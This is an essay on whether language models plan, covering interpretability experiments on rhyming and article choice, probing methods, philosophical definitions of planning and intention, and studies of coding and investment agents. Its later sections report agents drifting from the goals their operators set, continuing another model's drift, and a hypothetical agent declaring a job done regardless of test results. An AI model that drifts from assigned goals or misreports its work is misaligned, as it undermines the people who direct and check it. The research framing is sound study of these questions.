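Counting valid plans doesn't show how a model produced them, so some researchers look for plans in a model's internal activity. Most use some version of the criterion that a system plans if it represents a future result, even a single word, before producing it, and this representation influences the steps that lead to it.

Rhyming verse is a convenient test because the rhyme restricts the last word of a line but not the words before it. If a model generated those earlier words without taking the rhyme into account, there could easily be no last word that both rhymed and made sense.

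### A rabbit at the end of the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that it had improvised, choosing a word that rhymed and fit the subject of carrots only when it reached the end of the line.

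To check, they trained a substitute network that approximately reproduces the model's activity with 30 million units called features. Many of these features respond to a recognisable word or idea. They traced which features had led to "rabbit", then strengthened or suppressed those features in Claude itself.

The important activity was on the newline token that ends the first line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for the rhyming words "rabbit" and "habit" before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended that line with "habit" instead. They could also insert "green", a word they had found in a different poem, even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The same change had no effect at any other token.

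The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model no longer led up to a comparison and instead described the hunger as "a powerful habit".

Lindsey and colleagues then inserted the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a line about clouds and rain, inserting "green" produced "And all the world is wet and green". Inserting "rabbit" in the same poem produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the features seem to represent the meaning of the word as well as the word itself.

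This is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can settle on an ending first and write towards it, but weaker evidence about how often it does so. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed the others or because the model does not always plan. They call their examples existence proofs and say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

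### The word and its context

Hanna and Ameisen turned the idea into a definition. Suppose a model has read *n* tokens. It engages in what they call latent planning if it has an internal representation of some word or idea *t* that meets two conditions:

1. The representation causes the model to produce *t* at a later position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1. They call this forward planning.
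2. The representation causes the model to produce a context that suits *t*. They call this backward planning.

The second condition excludes many cases that meet the first. When a model reads "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so its representation of "Austin" has not shaped the context.

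Their main example does meet both conditions. The model must continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". If it is going to write "accountant", the next word should be "an", so it has to select the noun before the article. In the largest model they examined internally, Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the description activated features for "accountant", which then activated other features that promote "an".

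Smaller models in the same family did worse. The test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", which takes no planning and is right 77% of the time. The 4-billion model did better, the 8-billion model did better still, and the 14-billion model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

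The researchers then set the features for the noun to zero in cases where a model had correctly chosen "an", which made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features did not help. These interventions had little effect when the noun takes "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

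A simpler explanation would be that the network stores "accountant" and "an" so similarly that activating one directly promotes the other. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing all the other features, so that the noun could influence the article only directly. The effect became much weaker, which suggests that the noun influences the article partly through the features in between.

Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. That explanation is less plausible for a second task, where some dogs leave and the model has to write how many remain. Small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but did not use it to choose the verb. Models with 8 billion parameters or more correctly wrote "is".

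### Couplets in other models

Hanna and Ameisen also tested the Qwen-3 models on 985 opening lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When they intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for another, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The larger models therefore showed forward planning.

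To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from each second line and had the model supply it again while pushing it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often whether the rest of the line came from the original version or from the one written with the new rhyme. The words leading up to the rhyme had changed, but they did not suit the new rhyme any better.

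The network's activity suggests this is because the model starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features for "almost the end of a line" cause it to attend to the first line and carry over the rhyme. In a few couplets, a feature for a particular word became active slightly earlier, such as one for "night" before "in the night". Strengthening such features while the model continued children's stories sometimes produced a suitable lead-up to the word, but even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and led up to it suitably.

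Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the difference between a model's average activity on lines with one rhyme and on lines with another, then added it to the model's activity at the end of the first line. In one case this turned "Soaring above where true joy will sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

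They then gave each model only its second line, with the last word removed, and asked it to finish the line. Every model supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have made that rhyme more likely. This tests the effect of context better than Hanna and Ameisen's experiment, in which the continued push towards the new rhyme may have masked that effect.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. In one model that Maar and colleagues examined more closely, two parts of the network carried information about the rhyme throughout the second line, but they affected the choice of words only at certain points, usually towards the end. A model that chooses "golden" because "light" is coming is preparing for the rhyme only a word or so ahead.

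The effect of an intervention also depends on where researchers make it. In *Where's the Plan?*, researchers replaced a model's activity at a single token with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Doing this at the newline redirected up to 63% of Gemma-3-27B's lines, but almost none of Qwen3-32B's or Llama-3.1-70B's. Those two models responded only when the researchers replaced the activity at the last word of the first line.

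The next line has to rhyme with that last word, so changing a model's representation of it would change the rhyme even if the model did not select a rhyme until it reached the end of the line. Maar and colleagues could reliably steer most of the models they tested only at this word. For these models, the steering is weak evidence of forward planning, and the lines that lead up to their rhymes are better evidence.

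Very small models may choose a word only just before producing it. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) raised the probability of the word "around" from about one in 20 million to 46% in a model with 2 billion parameters, but only by intervening at the token immediately before the word. In later experiments, interventions at the newline had no effect. Choosing the next word is not planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which requires *k* to be greater than 1.

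### Planning and improvising in one model

A single model may plan on some occasions and not others. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for features that promote a word the model has not yet reached. A feature counts as planning if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the later word, and removes the later word from the output. If the feature matters only immediately before the later word, the model counts as improvising.

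Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, answered the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features passed the test. Features for "habit" made a difference only at the last word, so the model seems to have found a good rhyme without planning it.

The same model did appear to plan when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of school subjects and marks by mark. Python counts from 0, so the mark is item 1 in each pair. The model wrote the name of the list and then a comma, which introduces the instruction to sort by item 1. Features for "1" were already active when it chose the comma, eight tokens before the "1" itself. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

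Nainani and colleagues took 60 coding tasks that the model had solved and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They left out cases where the later word was already in the prompt, or where suppressing a feature produced nonsense. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one of its failures, features for the right formula competed with features for a wrong one, and suppressing the wrong ones led to the right answer. The researchers conclude that instruction training refined an ability to plan that the model already had. However, 24 tasks is a small sample, and they had chosen tasks that the trained version could solve.

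At least one of their examples shows that the test can be too generous. The model had to write a function for the tetrahedral numbers, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the researchers traced its planning for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. A language model processes each token without access to later ones, so at "find" it had not yet processed what it was supposed to find. The feature at that word could not have been part of a plan for this formula, although later ones might have been. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that pass the test mostly promote words unrelated to the task.

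### Why reading a future word is not enough

In many earlier studies, researchers trained a probe to predict a later word from a model's internal activity, and took success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen's counterexample is a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the tenth number from the activity at the second, even though the model only has to add two each time.

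In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two models to guess the heights of random people in the UK, in lists of 60. They measured planning by how well a model's earlier activity predicted its later guesses. Predictions improved as the lists grew, and became almost perfect for one model. But the models always chose their most likely token, and a model that had fallen into a repetitive pattern would produce the same result. An intervention could have distinguished planning from repetition.

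Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story by introducing a new animal. In some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the last token of the prompt. To check whether the models used this information, they replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the second animal in fewer than 10% of cases. Similarly, in the Qwen and Llama models in *Where's the Plan?*, probes could read the coming rhyme at the newline, but changing the activity there had almost no effect.

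A probe can also compute an answer that the network does not represent. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested whether models represent paths they do not choose. In one version of the experiment, knowing the chosen path was enough to identify the other one, so a probe could have succeeded by elimination. When Sion removed this clue, the probe was right 52% of the time, which is about chance. The models may still have represented the unchosen path without the probe detecting it.

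Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a newer method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent model, the method indicated that the model planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". Such a description is easier to understand than a probe's output, but an intervention is still needed to show that the model used the information described.

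### Stored for later or useful by accident

Even when a model uses information later, it may not have computed that information for the later use. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two explanations. In "pre-caching", the model computes something to help with a later token, even though it does not help with the next one. With "breadcrumbs", the model computes something for the next token that also turns out to be useful later. A courier who loads a ladder in the morning for an afternoon job, although it is in the way until then, is pre-caching. A courier who learns a street name while looking for one address, and later delivers to another on the same street, has benefited from a breadcrumb.

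To test whether language models prepare for later tokens, researchers trained some models so that the computation at each token was adjusted only to improve the prediction of the next one. If an ordinary model does much better than a model trained this way, it must be doing some work for later tokens, which is called pre-caching. The researchers found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, but more in larger ones.

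*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a test on Gemma 2 in which features that seemed to be stored for later contributed less to predicting tokens up to five places ahead than features that were useful immediately. The researchers conclude that the ability to predict later tokens comes from breadcrumbs, which are features that help predict the next token and also happen to help with later ones, and not from implicit planning.

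That is a reasonable conclusion about ordinary text, for which *Where's the Plan?* also found that probes could do no better than word frequencies at eight tokens ahead. But pre-caching is the wrong test of planning. The representation of "accountant" meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, yet it does not count as pre-caching because it helps the model choose the next word, "an". Conversely, a model could pre-cache a fact without letting it influence anything before it is needed.

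### Whether a represented word is a goal

A representation of "accountant" might be a prediction of the model's output rather than a goal. One way to tell is to test whether the model can work around an obstacle. Someone who wants to say "accountant" but has accidentally said "a" can continue with "qualified accountant". Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article and found that even the best models then wrote the intended noun only 30% to 40% of the time. But they looked for the noun only immediately after the article, so a repair such as "a qualified accountant" would have counted as a failure.

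The test with the dogs is more informative. When the researchers supplied "is" even though several dogs remained, the larger models tended to write "1". The models changed the result to fit the step, whereas an agent with a goal would normally choose a step that leads to the result it wants. The couplet study gives better evidence of a goal, because inserting "green" made Claude write a different line that led up to "green".

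It is also doubtful that choosing an article amounts to reasoning from an end to a means, because a learned association between "accountant" and "an" would produce the same choice. The choice can be described as such reasoning, since the model chooses "an" because "accountant" requires it, much as a backward search starts from the goal and works out what the last action needs. Unlike a learned association, though, means-ends analysis can set a further subgoal when the first means is unavailable.

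Hanna and Ameisen's experiments with Chinese suggest that a model matches earlier words to a planned noun partly by association. Chinese nouns need a measure word before them, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", and there are many to choose from. When the researchers swapped the features for one planned noun with those for another, the 14-billion-parameter model switched to the matching measure word about half the time. The effect was around half as large when they froze the features in between, so the noun features were partly promoting the measure word directly. A harder test would be to use the prompt to teach a model a new rule for articles, and see whether changing the planned noun changed the article to follow that rule.

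Some memorised phrases would pass the test. A model that recites "once upon a time" from the beginning would probably fail, because "once upon" is enough to produce "a" whether or not the model represents "time". But a phrase the model retrieves by its last word would pass, because representing that word would cause the model to produce the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that "night" produces "in the night" this way.

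If we apply the criterion to temperatures instead of words, a thermostat meets it too. When the thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a room at 16, the setting represents a result that does not yet exist, and it switches on the heating that produces that result. Turning the dial down to 18 changes both how long the heating runs and the room's final temperature.

A defender of the criterion could reply that the thermostat can do only one thing, while there are countless ways to write a line that ends in "rabbit". To count as planning, a system should choose among such alternatives because of what they lead to. A weaker reply is that a person sets the thermostat's dial, whereas Claude derived "rabbit" from the first line. It is weaker because a thermostat that set itself from the weather forecast would still not be planning in any interesting sense.

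There is some evidence that networks track alternatives. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that small models trained to find paths retained information about correct routes they did not take, and Claude had both "rabbit" and "habit" available at the newline. But retaining alternative results or routes is not the same as comparing what they would lead to. In the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues describe, "rabbit" promotes comparison phrases in general, and no step predicts how the line would turn out. The Sokoban networks come closer, because they store the moves as well as the destination and drop routes that run into a dead end.

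## Which conception each side of the language-model dispute assumes

People on different sides of the dispute about whether language models plan are often judging different things, as their definitions of planning show. A model that chooses the word "rabbit" and then writes a line leading up to it is planning by one definition, but that would not interest someone who wants to know whether the model can restack 400 blocks.

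### Four definitions

In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, Subbarao Kambhampati saw no compelling reason to believe that language models do "reasoning/planning as it is normally understood". He doesn't define the normal understanding, but he expects a planner to turn planning knowledge into an executable plan, and to work that plan out instead of remembering it. He compares testing a model to asking job applicants why manhole covers are round, which once revealed how they reasoned but now mostly shows who has practised on lists of interview questions. For the same reason, he thinks further training on solved planning problems could raise a model's score without showing that it can plan.

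Corrêa and colleagues define planning in the classical way, as "finding a sequence of actions that transforms an initial state into a goal state". They found that the newest models rival dedicated planning programs, and they conclude that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling". But they also take strong results across varied domains as a sign of genuine reasoning rather than memorisation, which is a claim about how the models produce plans.

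Hanna and Ameisen use "planning" to mean reasoning about "which actions must be taken (and in which order) to achieve a goal". They criticize most earlier researchers for looking inside models for a goal but not for reasoning directed at it. Their conception is closest to the psychologists', because it concerns how a system gets from a goal to the actions that achieve it.

Researchers who build agents use "planning" more broadly. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, describe it as the ability "to decompose high-level goals into coherent, multi-step strategies". *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) describes coding agents, which write and change software, in similar terms. Elsewhere in *Beyond Pipelines*, Sang and colleagues give a definition close to the classical one, and the planning methods they list vary as much as their definitions. In one, the language model only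 translates a task into PDDL, and a classical planner finds the plan. In another, the model writes out a chain of thought, so "planning" means almost the same as "thinking", as Hayes and Nash found it did in research on composition.

The survey also describes a newer kind of agent that uses reinforcement learning to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. By Sutton and Barto's definition, following a policy counts as planning only if the agent also computes with a model of its environment.

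| Who | What they judge | How they test it | Where the conception comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kambhampati and colleagues | The plan, and whether the model worked it out | Checking plans with software, and obfuscating names | Classical AI for the plan, psychology for the process |
| Corrêa and colleagues | The plan | Counting valid plans for new problems | Classical AI |
| Hanna and Ameisen | The network's internal activity | Interventions | Psychology, especially means-ends analysis |
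| Sang and colleagues | How an agent breaks up a task, and whether it succeeds | Benchmarks of long tasks | Hierarchical planning in AI and psychology |

### Invalid plans and retrieved plans

The sceptics combine a classical standard, that a plan must be valid, with a psychological claim, that language models retrieve plans instead of working them out. Kambhampati and colleagues compare a language model to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls "System 1", or fast, automatic thinking, and doubt that the model is also capable of slow, deliberate thinking.

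The classical standard does little to support the psychological claim. A database of correct routes meets the standard by retrieval alone. Someone who works out 20 moves in their head but forgets where one block is will fail it, even though they retrieved nothing.

Obfuscation is better evidence, but we can conclude from it that a model was retrieving only if we also assume that names don't affect a system that works plans out. This is true of classical planners but not of people. Millière and Buckner discuss the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. People do better when the rule is about underage drinking than when it is about letters and numbers, though the logic is the same, and few psychologists would conclude from this that people never reason.

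Retrieval was a reasonable explanation of the 2024 results, but obfuscation makes little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the same argument now counts against the sceptics. A sceptic could reply that Gemini retrieves a general method instead of a finished plan. Kambhampati's column suggests that in such cases, using a shortcut counts as reasoning only if the solver can establish from first principles that the shortcut is correct. Many people who stack blocks successfully would fail this test. GPT-5.6 Sol passed a version of it when it proved that its own planning programs were correct.

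Kambhampati and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on test scores. A language model takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the question, whereas principled reasoning should take longer on harder problems. This is a good reason to doubt that a single forward pass contains a long search. But a model that reasons in writing can spend more tokens on a harder problem, as Gemini did on the obfuscated tasks. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a chain of thought changes the original prompt. That may be true, but it doesn't stop the written steps from counting as reasoning, just as needing paper to multiply two large numbers doesn't stop a person's work from counting as multiplication.

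People also combine working out a plan with recalling one. A cook who starts from the usual outline of a Christmas dinner and adapts it for a vegetarian guest does both. Kambhampati includes recipes and past cases in the knowledge a planner needs, so a more useful question is how much a model does with what it retrieves.

### A coding agent and its task list

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and its owner asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent writes a list:

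1. Find the code that takes payments.
2. Write a test that reproduces the double charge.
3. Disable the "pay" button after the first click.
4. Run all the tests.

While working on the test, the agent discovers that another part of the program, not the button, sends the payment again when the bank is slow to reply. The agent changes step 3 to giving each payment its own number, so that the bank can ignore repeats. It carries out that step, and the tests pass.

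| Conception | Did the agent plan? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Classical AI | Not with its first list, which would not have fixed the fault | Whether the steps lead from the start to a precisely stated goal |
| Newell, Shaw and Simon | Probably | Whether the agent solved a simplified problem and used the solution as a guide |
| Miller, Galanter and Pribram | Yes | Whether a hierarchical process controlled the order of the steps |
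| The Hayes-Roths | Yes, opportunistically | Whether the agent chose its actions before carrying them out |
| Sutton and Barto | Unknown | Whether the agent used an environment model to improve its choices |
| Psychologists who define planning as simulation | Unknown | Whether the agent compared the outcomes of different fixes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Unknown | Whether an internal representation of a later step shaped the earlier ones |
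| Sang and colleagues | Yes | Whether the agent broke the goal into steps |
| Bratman | Unknown | Whether the agent settled on the steps and let them limit its later choices |

The clear "yes" answers depend on what anyone can read in the record of the agent's work. The "unknown" answers depend on how the agent produced the list or what role the list played afterwards, and finding that out takes experiments.

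The list itself may be little more than a routine. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents whose instructions normally include a similar plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Without the plan, agents built on the model Devstral-small still mostly worked in this order, and those built on GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproducing the bug. An agent might therefore write the shop's list in response to almost any bug report. The new third step is better evidence that the agent worked something out, because it deals with a fault the agent had only just found.

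### What commitment would require

None of the four sides tests for planning in Bratman's sense, although Pollack, Cohen and others designed AI agents around that idea decades ago. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies Bratman's account of intention to today's agents. *Proactive AI* (2026) takes a similar approach to chatbots, with a system that schedules future messages and can revise them when something new happens.

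Suppose the shop's agent has settled on numbering the payments, and on leaving the customer database alone because another team relies on it. Commitment would then require the agent to

- keep working on the repair when unrelated warnings appear or the owner complains about the colour of the page
- rule out any fix that changes the database, without weighing its other merits
- decide how to generate the numbers before it has to write the code that uses them
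- think again if the bank turns out to ignore the numbers, but not just because another method looks slightly neater.

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which follows Bratman, adds that agents track whether their attempts succeed. An agent that ran the tests but declared the job finished regardless of the result would not be tracking success.

Persistence alone is not enough. An agent that kept numbering the payments after learning that the bank ignores the numbers would fail the last requirement on the list.

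### Goal drift under pressure

The most relevant experiments measure goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. An agent might be told to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, while receiving emails from the fund's backers and news reports encouraging it to pursue profit. None of these messages ordered it to change its goal.

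The researchers scored drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it, its drift was 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift was 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to reduce emissions. Telling an agent to ignore every other aim reduced drift substantially. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all four models drifted somewhat.

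Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 rounds of pressure, but none of the newer models did, apart from minor fluctuations.

The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o-mini after that model had drifted from its original goal. The instructions still stated that goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Models that reason before answering drifted less, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

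In another test, the agent had to reduce emissions for 32 rounds and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund through the first phase and for ten rounds after it, before the newer models took over. Most recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable shares, but they did not sell the shares bought earlier. Only GPT-5.1 consistently completed the switch within ten rounds. Since the instructions explicitly required agents to use the whole budget, the others' behaviour resembles means-end incoherence, which is pursuing an end without taking all the necessary means.

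Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents would change course when they should. After 15 rounds, they rewrote an agent's instructions to give it the opposite goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on as before, while the Claude version that reasons before responding usually switched. The models that carried on may have done so because they had not detected the change, which would not be commitment.

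The absence of drift doesn't show commitment either. An agent's instructions remain in its context, the text it processes before each action, so it could decide afresh every time to follow them. Grünbaum raised the same possibility about people. These experiments also test whether an agent keeps a goal that someone else gave it, not whether it sticks to its own chosen way of reaching that goal.

### Following a plan in long tasks

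Liu and colleagues come closer to testing the second point, since they measured whether coding agents follow a plan. They analysed 21,120 runs by agents built on four models, under eight versions of the instructions. Their compliance score combines three measures:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Here coverage is the share of the plan's phases that the agent carries out, and order is the share it carries out in the right sequence. Fidelity falls if the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the relevant code and writes a fix without reproducing the bug or testing the result scores ½ for coverage, ½ for order and 1 for fidelity, or about 0.63 overall.

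Compliance varied widely between models and was 13% lower on average on a smaller set of harder problems. When the researchers repeated the plan every five steps, average compliance scores on solved problems ranged from 0.71 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.92 for Devstral-small. The reminders helped all four models solve more problems, which suggests that a plan has less influence as the record of the agent's work grows. An intention, by contrast, should persist by default, although people also keep to-do lists because they lose track of what they meant to do.

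Some departures from the plan were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. When the researchers told agents to fix the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small reproduced it first anyway. Each model also had 4 to 16 problems that it consistently solved only without the plan. In the cases Liu and colleagues examined, the plan led the model to write a faulty test, and the model then kept changing its fix to satisfy that test. An agent that was better at reconsidering would have rechecked the test. The researchers warn, however, that the models' training data may have included the solutions to these problems.

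The score can't show whether an agent is committed to a plan, because the researchers supplied the plan and the agent may never have adopted it. A better test would let the agent choose between two equally good designs, then later make the rejected one slightly more attractive. If the agent kept its choice when the losses from switching outweighed the gains, and switched when the gain was large, that would be good evidence of commitment.

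### Whether language models have intentions

Passing such a test would not persuade everyone that an agent has intentions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider two theories of what having intentions requires. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if they best explain its complex behaviour, whatever happens inside it. Coding agents are a promising case, since they pursue a goal through many steps, try again when something fails, and often "make an explicit bullet-point plan and then follow it". An interpretationist could call the agent's current plan its intention.

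Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. One is that the user sets the agent's goal. If this objection is about planning, it is weak, because Millgram's battalion commander also acts on other people's orders and is still at fault for failing to arrange the means. Another is that agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones. But an intention to repair the shop's program only has to last until the repair is finished, and Sang and colleagues describe agents that store past interactions.

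Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious objection. A small change in wording can make a language model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its actions as means to a single goal. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so an agent that plays chess on Tuesday need not share the aims of one that wrote poetry on Monday. Experiments by Menon and colleagues limit this reply, because some models pursued the wrong goal within a session whose instructions stated the right one. GPT-5.1 was much more stable, so the objection is stronger against some models than others.

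The other theory, representationalism, requires internal states that represent the world and play the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do represent the world, but they leave open whether these representations guide action steadily enough to count as beliefs or desires. They expect this theory to be easier to apply because researchers can examine a network's activity in full. To find an intention this way, researchers would have to show that some internal state settles what the agent will do and rules out conflicting options. The couplet studies show only that a representation of a later word can shape the words before it.

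Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly, in Millière and Buckner's summary, that we have good reason to think chatbots have beliefs and intentions, because we ordinarily say that chatbots answer questions, and answering a question presupposes both. A sceptic can reply that we also say a cash machine "wants" a PIN. Cappelen and Dever can respond that people mean it literally when they say a chatbot answered them.

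Other philosophers deny that language models have the intentions that meaning requires. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that speakers often need a specific intention to determine what an ambiguous word refers to, and that language models can't have such intentions. This argument, even if it is correct, would not settle whether an agent can plan. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who pronounces French sentences without knowing French still has beliefs and desires, even if the sentences mean nothing when that person says them.

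*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. "Intentionality" here partly means being about something, which is different from intending to do something. A map is about a city but doesn't intend anything. Similarly, an agent's internal states could be about the shop's payment code without the agent intending to repair it.

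The agent's task list is a plan as recipe, which the shop's owner could follow without the agent. Under Pollack's conditions, the agent has a plan as attitude only if it intends the steps as a way of stopping the double charges. The agent has the list in its context before each action, so it may just be following its own written instructions. But relying on a written list doesn't rule out commitment, since a forgetful person can be committed to the plans in their diary.

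One could test this by adding a pointless step to the list while the agent is working, such as renaming every file. If the agent carried out that step as readily as the ones it had chosen, the text would be controlling its behaviour, whether or not the agent had ever decided to do what the text described. The models that continued GPT-4o-mini's drift similarly acted on a record they had not produced. If the agent instead noticed that renaming files would not stop the double charges, and left the step out or asked about it, it would be treating the list as a means to its goal.
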